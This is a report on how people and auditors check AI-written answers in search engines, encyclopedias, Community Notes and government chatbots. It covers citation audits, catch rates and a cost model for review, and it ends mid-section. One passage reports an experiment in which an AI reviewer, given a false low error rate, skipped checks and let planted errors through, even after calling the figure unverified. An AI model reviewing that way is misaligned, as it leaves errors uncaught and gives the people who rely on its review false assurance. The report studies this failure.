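# Human oversight and verification of AI-generated explanations in public information systems

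## AI-written answers and the points at which people can check them

An AI-generated explanation is text that a language model writes to answer a question or summarise what is known, and that a public information system shows to its users. A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text by continuing them. Its paragraph about pension rules can be fluent even if it is wrong. Public information systems are services that the general public uses to find facts, such as search engines, encyclopedias and government websites. Who can check the text, and what they can do about a mistake, depends a good deal on the service.

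### Four kinds of service

Search summaries reach the most people. *User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search*, from the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, distinguishes these summaries, which typically appear above the ranked links in an ordinary search engine, from chatbots, which answer in a conversation and take follow-up questions. Google offers both, as AI Overviews and AI Mode respectively. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and over 1 billion for AI Mode. These are Google's own counts, and they include many people who never asked for an AI answer. By July, the company had combined the two into one search experience, according to its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026).

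Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025) found AI overviews on about 30% of UK searches, and 53% of adults said they saw such summaries often. Ofcom also counted 3 billion Google searches a month in the UK, so if the 30% holds for Google, some 900 million results pages a month include an AI overview. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), a post by the UK's Government Digital Service, cites Ofcom figures showing that three-quarters of online adults in the UK read the summaries at least sometimes. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), a survey of 7,533 people, found that a smaller share of adults, 54%, use AI tools in general. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) reports that 60% say they ever read them, 30% say they do not and 10% are not sure. The unsure group matters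 here because a person who cannot tell whether a summary came from an AI system has less reason to check it.

Google shows AI-generated summaries more often when people phrase their searches as questions. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries from a US location in March and April 2026. Google returned an overview for 13.7% of all the queries, 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 84.3% of those that began with "how". Half of the queries concerned sport, so the overall rate is a poor guide to everyday searching. The higher rate for questions is more informative, since it means people who want an explanation are the most likely to get an AI-generated one.

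Volunteers write and revise Wikipedia's articles, which can stay up for years, and every change leaves a public record. A contributor may use a language model to draft a passage. A mistake in an article can also reappear in a search summary, since English Wikipedia was the second most cited site in the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected, with 4.39% of all references.

Notes on social media posts are much shorter. In Community Notes, on the platform X, volunteers attach a few sentences of context or correction to a post, other volunteers rate the note, and X shows it widely only if the ratings meet its threshold. AI systems now draft some of the notes. The last group is government chatbots. The example here is GOV.UK Chat, which GDS launched in the GOV.UK app in May 2026 to answer questions using official guidance.

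### How a retrieval-based system produces an answer

Search summaries and government chatbots mostly rely on retrieval-augmented generation, also known as grounding. The system looks for relevant pages first and has the language model write from them, so that the answer does not rest only on what the model absorbed in training. In outline it goes like this:

1. A person types a question, and the system turns it into search queries. Google, in its guide for website owners, uses the term "query fan-out" for the practice of generating several at once. Its example is a question about fixing a lawn full of weeds, which might produce separate searches for herbicides, for removal without chemicals and for prevention.
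2. A search engine runs the queries against an index, which is a stored and searchable collection of pages. For Google the index covers the public web. A government service can restrict it to official guidance.
3. The system takes extracts from the pages that rank highest and passes them to the language model together with the question.
4. The model writes an answer in its own wording, often merging several pages into one paragraph.
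5. The system shows the answer with links to pages that are meant to support it.

Before these steps, Google decides whether to show an overview. Xu and colleagues report that, according to Google, this depends on whether an AI answer would add something to the ordinary results and on its systems' level of confidence in the quality of the response. Google does not publish the thresholds.

The links are the part of this process that a reader can inspect, but a link beside a sentence does not necessarily show where the sentence came from. In 2025 documentation, Google says its models identify more supporting pages while generating a response, so some links may lead to pages that the system found after it had begun to write. In the overviews that Xu and colleagues studied, the median number of references was eight, and 29.8% of the cited domains did not appear among the first-page results for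 the same search, so the links do not simply repeat those results. Google has been moving links closer to the relevant text, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search* describes. This makes the right page quicker to find, but a person still has to read the page to check whether it supports the sentence.

Mistakes can enter at any step. The search may return an outdated page, an extract may stop just before the sentence that states an exception, or the model may combine details from two pages that describe different schemes.

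### Four faults

To distinguish the possible faults, suppose a county council publishes a web page stating that residents aged 66 or over can have a free bus pass if they have lived in the county for at least six months. Someone then asks a search engine who can get the pass.

The answer falsely gives the qualifying age as 60. The true age is 66, so a 62-year-old who relies on the answer will make a wasted application.

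The answer adds that the pass is valid on the river ferry and links to the council's page, which doesn't mention ferries. The ferry company may accept the pass, but the claim is still *unsupported*, meaning that the cited source doesn't back it up.

Every word of the answer "Residents aged 66 or over can have a free bus pass" has a basis in the source, but the answer omits the minimum period of residence. A 70-year-old who moved to the county last month would wrongly think they qualify.

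An answer can summarize its source faithfully and still be wrong because the source is wrong. The council raised the age to 67 in the spring, but nobody updated the page, so the answer gives the previous age along with the conditions exactly as the page lists them.

These faults call for different checks. A reader can catch the wrong age by opening the link. The same check exposes the ferry claim, but only if the reader looks through the whole page and notices that there is no mention of ferries. The missing residence rule is harder to spot, because a reader who finds the matching sentence about age seems to have confirmed the answer. The reader needs a second source or knowledge of the subject to detect the outdated rule, because even a careful reading of the council's page won't reveal it.

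The same limits apply to the most common research method, which splits an answer into atomic claims and compares each with the cited pages. An atomic claim is the smallest piece of text that can be judged true or false by itself, such as "the pass is free" or "the minimum age is 66". Xu and colleagues used this method and found 11.0% of claims unsupported, a figure that covers contradicted claims, claims on which the sources conflict, and claims that the retrieved source text does not address. They label the last kind "omitted", which is easy to confuse with a condition that the answer leaves out. The method misses such a condition because it never becomes an atomic claim. It also misses a wrong source.

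### Who can check, and when

Verification means finding out whether a statement in an AI-generated explanation is correct, or whether its source supports it. Anyone with time and access to evidence can do it. Human oversight is verification by someone who also has the power to correct, withhold or withdraw the explanation.

An editor who checks an answer before publication sees the complete draft, can ask for its sources, and can rewrite a sentence, restore a missing condition or reject the text. Checking at this point protects the public best, because the errors an editor catches reach nobody. It works only when publication can wait, as with an encyclopedia article. A search summary is written within moments of the question, which leaves no time for an editor to review it. For services that answer on demand, editors can instead correct the source pages in advance, which would have fixed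 the outdated bus pass rule but none of the other three faults.

Volunteers who rate a draft also act before most of the public sees it. In Community Notes, a rater sees the post, the proposed note and its links, and can rate the note helpful or unhelpful. No single rater can publish or block a note, but raters as a group can withhold one through the platform's rule for combining their ratings. They cannot use a rating to correct a sentence that is nearly right.

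Readers are the last people who can check an AI-written answer, and they see only the finished text and its links. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes" and recommends following the links, looking in more than one place and asking the question in several versions. After searching, readers can also pick a "Web" filter that shows only text links, but no setting turns overviews off. They can report a problem by pressing a thumbs-down button, which sends Google their comment along with the latest query and its results. Because none of these options gives readers any say over what the next person sees, they can verify answers but don't exercise human oversight, and each reader has to repeat work that an editor would do once.

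An auditor tests a sample of answers, usually after publication, by asking the system a set of questions and judging its answers against evidence. This shows how often the system is wrong and on which subjects, which no single reader can see. An auditor inside the organisation may be able to have a feature changed or switched off. Google mentions trained reviewers who annotate data from Search and help to improve it. An outside auditor can only publish the results.

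In one outside audit, reported by The Indian Express, the AI startup Oumi ran 4,326 searches for The New York Times using SimpleQA, a standard set of test questions. It found 85% of the results accurate in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. Google objected that the test contains wrong information. Oumi also used an AI system to judge the answers, and such systems make mistakes of their own. The report's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on Google's 5 trillion searches a year, assumes that every search produces an overview. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. If overviews appear on 30% of searches, as in Ofcom's UK figure, the number drops to roughly 15 million. Both estimates also assume that people's everyday questions are as hard as the test's.

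### Catch rate and nominal oversight

To compare these checkers one needs two quantities. The error rate, *q*, is the share of AI drafts or answers that contain an error before anyone checks them. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of the errors present that a check finds and stops. Errors that remain after checking and reach the public are escaped errors, and for *N* drafts with one error at most in each, their number is

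*N* × *q* × (1 − *d*).

If 1,000 drafts have an error rate of 10%, 100 of them contain an error. A reviewer who reads and approves them all has a catch rate of zero, and the service publishes all 100 errors, just as it would have without a review. A reviewer who instead stops 60 of the faulty drafts has a catch rate of 0.6 and lets 40 through.

The first reviewer signed off on all 1,000 drafts, and 900 of those approvals were correct only because the drafts were already sound. The resulting 90% record may still make the reviewer look competent. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone needs to know how many errors the drafts contained, for instance by rechecking a sample more thoroughly or by planting known errors. They also need to count the sound drafts that each reviewer blocks, since anyone can reach a catch rate of 1 by rejecting everything.

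Nominal oversight is review that exists on paper but has almost no effect on what is published. The clearest example is a reviewer who approves everything. A low number of corrections does not establish that oversight is nominal, because if only one draft in a thousand contains an error, an excellent reviewer will also change very little. Distinguishing an excellent reviewer from an inattentive one requires the catch rate, which is the share of errors the reviewer catches. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, can lower the catch rate towards zero. But nominal oversight is defined by its effect on what the public reads, so it can also occur without this bias, as when a sceptical reviewer has ten seconds per draft or no authority to hold one back.

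## Citations: tracing a claim back to its source

Following the links in an AI-generated explanation is the form of verification open to the most people, because it takes only a browser and some time. Researchers who audit search engines do the same for thousands of answers, using written rules for what counts as support. Their results depend a good deal on those rules, and audits of Google's AI Overviews alone have found rates of unsupported claims from 11% to about half.

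### How a citation check works

The check starts by splitting the answer into atomic claims, each of which makes sense alone. Xu and colleagues give the example of an overview of the 2026 NFL Draft, where American football teams choose new players. Their software turned a few sentences and a timetable into 13 claims. The timetable entry for the first round became a full sentence with the event's name, date, hour and time zone. The overview also named ESPN among the channels broadcasting the draft, but the list of claims has no entry for ESPN itself, so the rest of the check would miss it.

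Next, the checker matches each claim to the page cited for it. A link at the end of a sentence may apply to the whole sentence or only to its last few words, so the checker needs a rule for deciding which, and for deciding whether a page linked elsewhere in the answer can count as support.

The next step is to read the source. Google often links to a particular passage, which is quick to read, but the evidence or an exception to the claim may be further down the page.

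Finally, the checker judges whether the page supports the claim. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) tested this by asking whether an ordinary reader would accept the sentence with "according to the cited page" in front of it. In one of their examples, an AI answer included the claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet that orbits another star. According to the linked NASA page, researchers had used the telescope to confirm an exoplanet for the first time. The page does not support the claim, because confirming an exoplanet is not the same as photographing one. A hurried reader could still easily accept the citation, since the telescope, the exoplanet and the word "first" all appear on the page.

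### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu and colleagues sum up such judgments in two figures. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences about the outside world that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their sentence. Suppose an AI system answers a question about the county council's bus pass in five sentences with six citations:

| Sentence | Cited pages | Support |
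|---|---|---|
| The minimum age for the pass is 66. | Eligibility page | Full |
| Applicants need six months' residence and a passport photo. | Eligibility page, application form | Full, once the reader combines the two pages |
| The pass is valid on the river ferry. | Eligibility page | None |
| On weekdays the pass is valid from 9.30 a.m. | Timetable page | Full |
| A replacement card costs £10 and arrives within a week. | Fees page | The price only |

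The cited pages fully support three of the five sentences, so citation recall is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the six citations count as supporting their sentence, so citation precision is 4/6, or 67%. Those four include both citations for the sentence about residence and the photo, although each page supports only part of it. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, partial support counts if a sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one does so alone. The fees page does not count because no cited page supports the delivery time.

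Describing how well an answer is cited requires both precision and recall. A system could raise its recall by attaching hundreds of pages to every sentence, but its precision would fall sharply. An answer of twenty sentences with one accurate citation has a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%.

The result also depends on the unit of counting. The bus pass answer contains seven atomic claims, and the pages support five of them, or 71%. Someone who counts whole answers and requires full support would record a failure.

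### The 2023 audit

Liu and colleagues applied their measures to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, four early search engines that wrote answers with citations. They put 1,450 queries to each in February and March 2023. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four trained judges checked the answers, spending about four minutes on each one that had citations. Liu and colleagues collected three sets of judgments for 250 of the answers, and any two judges agreed more than 82% of the time.

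Average citation recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. Recall differed widely between products, at 68.7% for perplexity.ai and 11.1% for YouChat. Average recall was lower on the exam questions, at 44.3%, probably because few web pages answer them directly.

The judges also rated how helpful each answer seemed, and the systems whose answers seemed more helpful tended to have lower precision. The correlation was −0.96, though it compares only four averages. YouChat's answers seemed the most helpful and had the lowest precision, while Bing Chat's seemed the least helpful and had the highest. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains this pattern. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution from its sources, so its citations were accurate but its answer was off topic.

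All four products date from the first months of AI search, and none was Google's. Their scores are mainly of historical interest.

### The 2026 audit of AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues took their queries from Google's lists of trending searches, collected daily for 40 days in 19 subject categories. Their software typed each query into a fresh browser in Northern Virginia, so that earlier searches could not influence the results. The queries produced 7,583 overviews, of which 7,491 had both claims and readable sources. The software extracted 98,020 atomic claims from these, about 13 per overview. Trending searches follow the news, and the researchers warn that rarer and less urgent questions may give different results.

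A language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, checked the claims in each overview against the full text of the cited pages, any of which could support any claim. It classified 84.6% of the claims as directly supported and another 4.4% as supported in broader terms.

Most of the unsupported 11.0% were claims for which no cited page had the information (7.0% of all claims). For example, one overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticket seller that none of the cited pages mentioned. In another 2.7% of cases, a cited page contradicted the claim. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages gave conflicting information, for instance about whether a film came out in 2023 or 2024.

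Two people checked samples of this work by hand. In 100 overviews, they found only 24 faulty claims among the 1,379 that the software had extracted, but the software had also missed 273 facts, or about one in six. They then rejudged 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each of its five labels, and agreed with 98. They upheld all 60 verdicts against a claim, which is good evidence that the 11.0% does not consist of careless rejections. The evidence is weaker for faults that Grok missed. Both of Grok's mistakes overstated the support for a claim, and one was among the 20 verdicts of direct support. If that rate held for all 82,933 claims with this label, Grok would have overstated the support for about 4,000 of them.

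A larger uncertainty comes from missing pages. Xu and colleagues did not collect text from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which overviews often cite, so Grok could not check claims against them. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cite them, the unsupported rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Live information also caused false alarms. A temperature could be correct when Google wrote the overview but differ from the weather page by the time the software read it. This is the main reason only 48% of claims in the climate category passed.

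A check of an overview applies only to the version that was checked. Xu and colleagues compared overviews that Google produced for the same query on different days and found identical wording in 0.06% of the pairs and the same set of links in 0.24%.

### Oumi's test for The New York Times

Oumi's test, which the newspaper published in April 2026, checked whether overviews were accurate and whether their sources supported them. To check accuracy, Oumi used the language model GPT-5 to compare each overview with the known answer to a SimpleQA question. The score, which rose from 85% to 91%, measures only whether the overview answered Oumi's question correctly. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes a case in which Google gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date of death.

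Oumi used its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the cited sources supported every claim in an overview. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56% between the two rounds. The newer overviews were right more often, but their links were less useful for confirming the answers.

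Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), bases the comparison on 158 questions for which the company obtained usable overviews and citations in both rounds. In its diagram, 37% and 56% are shares of all the answers to those questions. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. The increase since October is based only on those 158 questions, but the February finding also holds in a larger set of 1,609 overviews, where 842 of the 1,472 correct answers (57%) contained at least one unsupported claim.

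Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes". He criticised the errors in SimpleQA and said its questions were unlike real searches. Webb replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA results on a smaller, fact-checked version that Google made. That addresses the errors reasonably well, but not the complaint about unrealistic questions, since Google's version draws on the same questions. SimpleQA is hard by design; according to The Decoder, OpenAI built it from questions that at least one AI model had failed. Mistakes in the answer key matter less for the 56%, because whether a page supports a sentence does not depend on the key.

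A more serious weakness of that figure is its reliance on an AI judge. Webb reports a hand check of 25 correct overviews, in which the model made no false positives and about 3% false negatives. The sample is small, and Oumi sells the technology behind the judge. In an outside test of the public version, HallOumi, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026, *Does the Citation Matter?*) compared it with human coders on 100 statements from AI Overviews, and the two agreed on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, HallOumi rejected a statement that people accepted. HallOumi++ may well be better, but a judge that errs in this direction would make the overviews look worse than they are.

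### Why 11% and 56% can both hold

Xu and colleagues' 11% is the share of claims that were unsupported, whereas the 56% is the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim. Suppose every answer contains ten claims, each with an independent 11% chance of being unsupported. The chance that all ten are supported is 0.89^10, or about 31%, so about 69% of answers would contain at least one unsupported claim.

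The faults in an answer are unlikely to be independent. If the search step misses the right page, every claim that needed that page will lack support, while an overview built on one good page may have no faults at all. Xu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They found at least one fault in 58% of overviews, compared with the 78% or so expected if faults were independent and each overview had 13 claims. Part of this gap arises because short overviews contain fewer claims that could be faulty. A small group of overviews were very bad, including 64 that had no supported claims.

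The two studies don't agree, even though the 58% is close to Oumi's result. Oumi's overviews had only about three claims each, and its model classified 33% of the claims as unsupported. With three independent claims and an 11% fault rate, about 30% of the answers would contain a fault, not 57%.

Several differences could account for the rest. Oumi accepted as evidence only the passages that Google's links point to, so a claim supported elsewhere on the page failed. Xu and colleagues accepted anything in the full text of any cited page they had collected. Webb says Oumi judged sentence by sentence, and a sentence fails if any part of it lacks support, as the replacement card did in the bus pass example. Oumi's questions were also harder, and its judge was a different model. Nobody has run both methods on the same overviews, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

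### Baby care, pregnancy and health

Errors do more harm when people ask about health. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, ran 1,508 queries about baby care and pregnancy in April 2025 and judged the answers by hand. An AI Overview appeared for 84% of the queries. For 322 queries, Google also showed a featured snippet, a passage it takes from a web page and displays in its own box.

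The overview and the snippet were inconsistent in about a third of these cases. Most of the conflicts (18.7% of all pairs) involved numbers, such as times or ranges that did not overlap. Another 1.8% of pairs gave opposite answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and 11.8% differed in other ways, for example in the conditions they set or how serious they made a risk sound. People who read only the highlighted words would have seen a conflict in 41% of cases.

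Hu and colleagues did not test whether the linked pages supported the answers, so their result does not measure citation recall or precision. It does raise a problem that opening the links may not solve, because a parent could check the sources of the snippet and the overview, find that each page supports its answer, and still not know which answer to follow.

Agnoli and colleagues did test support in September 2026. They asked Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. The HallOumi model found support for 47.1% of the statements it could compare with a cited page. Correcting for the model's strictness raised the estimate to 56.7% (range 45% to 69%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. Liu and colleagues' definition of citation recall counts such claims as unsupported.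 Including them would lower the corrected figure to about 40%, leaving aside statements whose cited pages the researchers could not fully read.

These results are far worse than those of Xu and colleagues, who found support for 94.8% of claims in their health category, the highest share of any subject. But that category contained only 74 overviews, all for trending searches, while the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a complicated case. Agnoli and colleagues also note that the two studies used different judges. The choice of claims may matter just as much. In one case from Agnoli and colleagues, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of its cited pages contained that advice. Xu and colleagues had instructed their software to skip advice and instructions, which make up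 much of what people act on in answers to health questions, so this sentence would probably never have reached their judge.

### What a citation cannot show

The source can be wrong, like the council's outdated page. When Oumi asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, one year late, and cited a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia article that gave conflicting information. Someone who read all three would notice the conflict but still not know which year was right. Someone who opened only a page with the wrong year would become more confident in the wrong answer.

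Readers can check who published a page, but the audits don't give them a simple rule about which sources Google cites. Xu and colleagues scored the cited websites for credibility and found them better on average than the first page of ordinary results, but the advantage disappeared when they compared only the top five results. Agnoli and colleagues scored individual health pages and found that those cited in overviews did slightly worse than the top five results on four of six criteria, including whether a qualified author or recognised institution was responsible for the page.

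The same researchers looked for a connection between citations and accuracy. They had GPT-4.1 mark each overview against the doctors' criteria, and the overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy. Overviews with a larger share of supported statements were no more accurate; the correlation was 0.01. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them on accuracy and completeness combined. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may answer largely from its training and find suitable links afterwards, or that the cited pages may be out of date. Both AI judges make mistakes, which would blur a real connection, so a weak one may exist.

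Omissions like the missing residence rule were common in these health overviews, which earned only 21.6% of the available points for completeness. HealthBench's criteria suit longer answers than Google usually gives, so some of the low score reflects brevity. Missing content also accounted for 89% of the points the overviews lost on accuracy. Hu and colleagues found advice to consult a health professional in just 11% of the overviews on baby care and pregnancy, although they acknowledge that no agreed standard exists for which answers need it. The doctors behind HealthBench had listed in advance what a good answer should contain, which made the gaps visible. A reader who doesn't know the subject has no such list, and will find a missing warning through the links only if a cited page includes it and they read that far.

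## What a check costs and when it is worth making

Whether an answer is worth checking depends on how long the check takes, how often the answers are wrong and how much harm an error does. The judges in Liu and colleagues' audit spent about four minutes on each answer that had citations. Someone who only wants to know where to collect a bus pass may not have that long, and a mistake might be less trouble than the check.

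### The parts of the cost

Someone checking an AI answer about the county council's bus pass first needs to find the source. This takes almost no effort if the answer links to the right page, but without a link they have to search for it themselves.

The reader then has to go through the source. This takes longest when the claim is unsupported, like the one about the ferry, because the reader has to go through the whole page. Judging whether the source supports a claim takes a few seconds for a number and longer when the question is about wording, such as whether confirming an exoplanet is the same as photographing one.

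A check requires knowledge of the subject as well as time, and extra time doesn't always make up for a lack of knowledge. A council officer would notice the missing residence rule at once, while a newcomer to the county could read the same answer repeatedly without suspecting that anything was missing.

The last part is repair. An editor who finds an error has to find the correct information and rewrite the sentence, and a reader has to look for a better answer. When sources disagree, as they did about the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, repair can take longer than finding the error.

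Ma (2026) writes in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that a reviewer checking a scientific paper has to identify the main claims, find the evidence for each, work out the unstated assumptions and decide whether the evidence supports the claims. An author needs to work out this structure only once, but ordinary prose leaves much of it implicit, so every reader who wants to check the paper has to reconstruct it. If an AI system wrote the text, there may never have been a structure to recover. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram linking claims to evidence, so that people can check one claim at a time. This is a position paper and reports no measurements of time saved. Its point about repeated work applies equally to encyclopedia articles and search summaries, which have far more readers than a scientific paper has reviewers.

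AI has made writing much cheaper, but it has not reduced the cost of checking as much. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both costs for deliberately false news articles written for the study by seven language models. An article cost 1.45 US cents to write on average. Checking it cost 17.86 cents, about 12 times as much, even though the checker was an AI agent with web search rather than a person. Searches made up roughly two-thirds of the checking cost.

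The ratio of checking cost to writing cost ranged from 3.6 for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for those by Grok 4.1 Fast. Nearly all of this variation comes from the cost of writing, because checking an article cost about 15 to 22 cents whichever model wrote it. Honest explanations may be cheaper to check than articles designed to mislead, but a human checker costs more than an AI agent. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, the four minutes that Liu and colleagues' judges needed would cost a dollar.

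### How long a reviewer should look

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a simple model to calculate how much checking is worthwhile. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Lijo, an independent researcher, prepared it with substantial help from the AI system Claude. The mathematics comes from search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy.

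The model counts everything in minutes of somebody's time and uses four quantities:

- *q* is the error rate of the drafts, as before.
- *k* is the average time it takes to find an error if there is one.
- *R* is the time it takes to repair an error once the reviewer has found it.
- *c* is the time that an escaped error costs later, whoever has to spend it.

The model treats checking as a search in which an error that the reviewer hasn't found yet is as likely to turn up in the next minute as in any earlier one. After *V* minutes, the catch rate is then

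*d* = 1 − e^(−*V*/*k*).

If *k* is 5 minutes, a reviewer catches 63% of the errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15. The reviewer catches fewer errors with each additional minute because fewer drafts still contain one.

The expected cost of a draft is the checking time, plus the repairs, plus the harm from errors that escape:

*V* + *q* × *d* × *R* + *q* × (1 − *d*) × *c*.

Catching an error saves *c* − *R* minutes, since the service pays for a repair and avoids the later harm. At the start of a check, the reviewer finds errors at a rate of *q*/*k* per minute, so each minute of checking saves *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k* minutes. Checking pays only if this is more than the one minute it costs, which means that the error rate has to be above

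*q*\* = *k*/(*c* − *R*).

As the check goes on, the saving per minute shrinks by the factor e^(−*V*/*k*). The reviewer should stop when it has fallen to exactly one minute. Solving for *V* gives the best checking time:

*V*\* = *k* × ln(*q*/*q*\*).

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and it costs 600 minutes if it escapes. The threshold *q*\* is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The formulas then give these results:

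| Error rate before checking | Best checking time per draft | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

The number of escaped errors is the same in the first four rows because a reviewer who follows the formula stops when the share of drafts with an undiscovered error has dropped to 0.85%, whatever it was at the start. If a better AI system cuts the error rate from 10% to 3%, the reviewer saves six minutes per draft, but the public sees as many errors as before. Published text becomes more accurate only when the AI system's error rate falls below 0.85% and the reviewer stops checking drafts altogether.

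The table also shows why an employer would need to know the drafts' error rate before judging a reviewer by catch rate. With drafts this accurate and these costs, a reviewer who checks for the right length of time catches only 15% of the errors, which can look negligent.

Making errors easier to find improves what the public reads. Suppose links to the exact passage halve *k* to 2.5 minutes. With an error rate of 10%, the best checking time falls from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes, and escaped errors drop from 8.5 to 4.2 per 1,000 drafts. With an error rate of 1%, the best checking time rises from 50 seconds to about two minutes, because a quick search is now more likely to find an error.

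Checking also limits how much time an AI system can save. Lijo illustrates this with GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional tasks, in which experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to assess a draft. If someone must spend 109 minutes reviewing every draft, even instant and flawless drafts would make the work only 3.7 times faster.

### Trusting the AI too much

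So far the reviewer has known the true error rate. Now suppose that 30% of the drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes only 3% do. With the costs in Lijo's example, the reviewer checks each draft for 6.3 minutes instead of 17.8 and makes fewer repairs, so the total time spent per draft falls by about 12 minutes.

Escaped errors rise tenfold, from 0.85% of drafts to 8.5%. At 600 minutes each, the additional errors add 45.8 minutes per draft. Even after subtracting the time saved on review, the reviewer's misplaced trust wastes 33.5 minutes per draft. A manager who looks only at time sheets will miss this loss, because they show only that the reviewer has become faster.

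Overestimating the error rate causes a much smaller loss than underestimating it. A reviewer who believes the rate is ten times higher than it is will check for 11.5 minutes too long, but the additional errors found in that time reduce the net loss to 7 minutes. When the true rate is uncertain, it is therefore safer to assume that the AI is worse than it seems. The rate is usually uncertain because a service can learn it only by checking samples, and it needs hundreds of samples without errors to show that the rate is below 0.85%.

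### What the model leaves out

These results depend on the assumptions that a draft contains at most one error that matters and that repairing it doesn't introduce another. They also depend on the reviewer counting all the harm from an error that gets past review, including harm to other people. Finally, the reviewer must decide in advance how long to look and use all of that time, even after finding something.

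Lijo tested what happens if a reviewer stops at the first error instead. Escaped errors are then no longer constant. They make up 0.60% of drafts when the error rate is 30% and 0.84% when it is 2%, so slightly more errors escape when the AI system is better.

Changing the search rule affects the results more. If most errors turn up early in a check, or most turn up late, the logarithmic formula for the best checking time no longer holds and the rate of escaped errors doesn't stay constant. But Lijo proves that under any search rule, a reviewer who overrates the AI never checks for longer, and never lets fewer errors through, than one who judges it accurately.

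The model also assumes that a long enough check will find any error, which isn't true of an error in the source itself, like the council's outdated age limit. The formula also in effect leaves out the time it takes to find and open the source. With an error rate of 3%, the best check saves an average of 6.4 minutes after subtracting the time spent checking. If the reviewer needs seven minutes to locate the source, checking loses time.

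### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in 540 sessions. The reviewer received short financial briefs, each with nine figures about three companies. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them, such as a number from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

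When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. This matches the model's assumption that additional effort brings diminishing returns. When the reviewer knew the true error rate and could choose how many figures to look up, it checked more as the rate rose. The formula recommends a gradual increase, but in 96% of 120 reviews the reviewer looked up either nothing or everything, and it switched between the two close to the 4.5% threshold. Because the brief had only nine figures, the reviewer could check them all, and at error rates of 10% or more it always did so and missed nothing. The experiment therefore could not show the small, steady number of missed errors that the model predicts.

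The test of misplaced trust used 40 briefs, 12 of which contained an error. When the instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer caught all 12 errors. When they gave it as 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 briefs and missed 9 errors. By the figures in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 to the errors it missed.

Lijo then added a warning to treat claims about the AI's track record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but checked nothing, and 7 of the 12 errors still went undetected.

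None of this shows how people behave. Lijo used a single AI model, told it how much time a check or a missed error would take, and planted the errors. The experiment was also too small to detect anything but large effects. Skipping the check was reasonable when the reviewer was told the error rate was 3%, because the expected loss was 18 minutes and a full check would take 27. The reviewer failed because that rate was false, which is still a useful warning for services that tell their reviewers how accurate an AI system is.

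### How people weigh effort against stakes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence about people. It reports five experiments with a total of 731 participants, recruited online. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits, only one of which was reachable from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted, which is 1 minus the catch rate.

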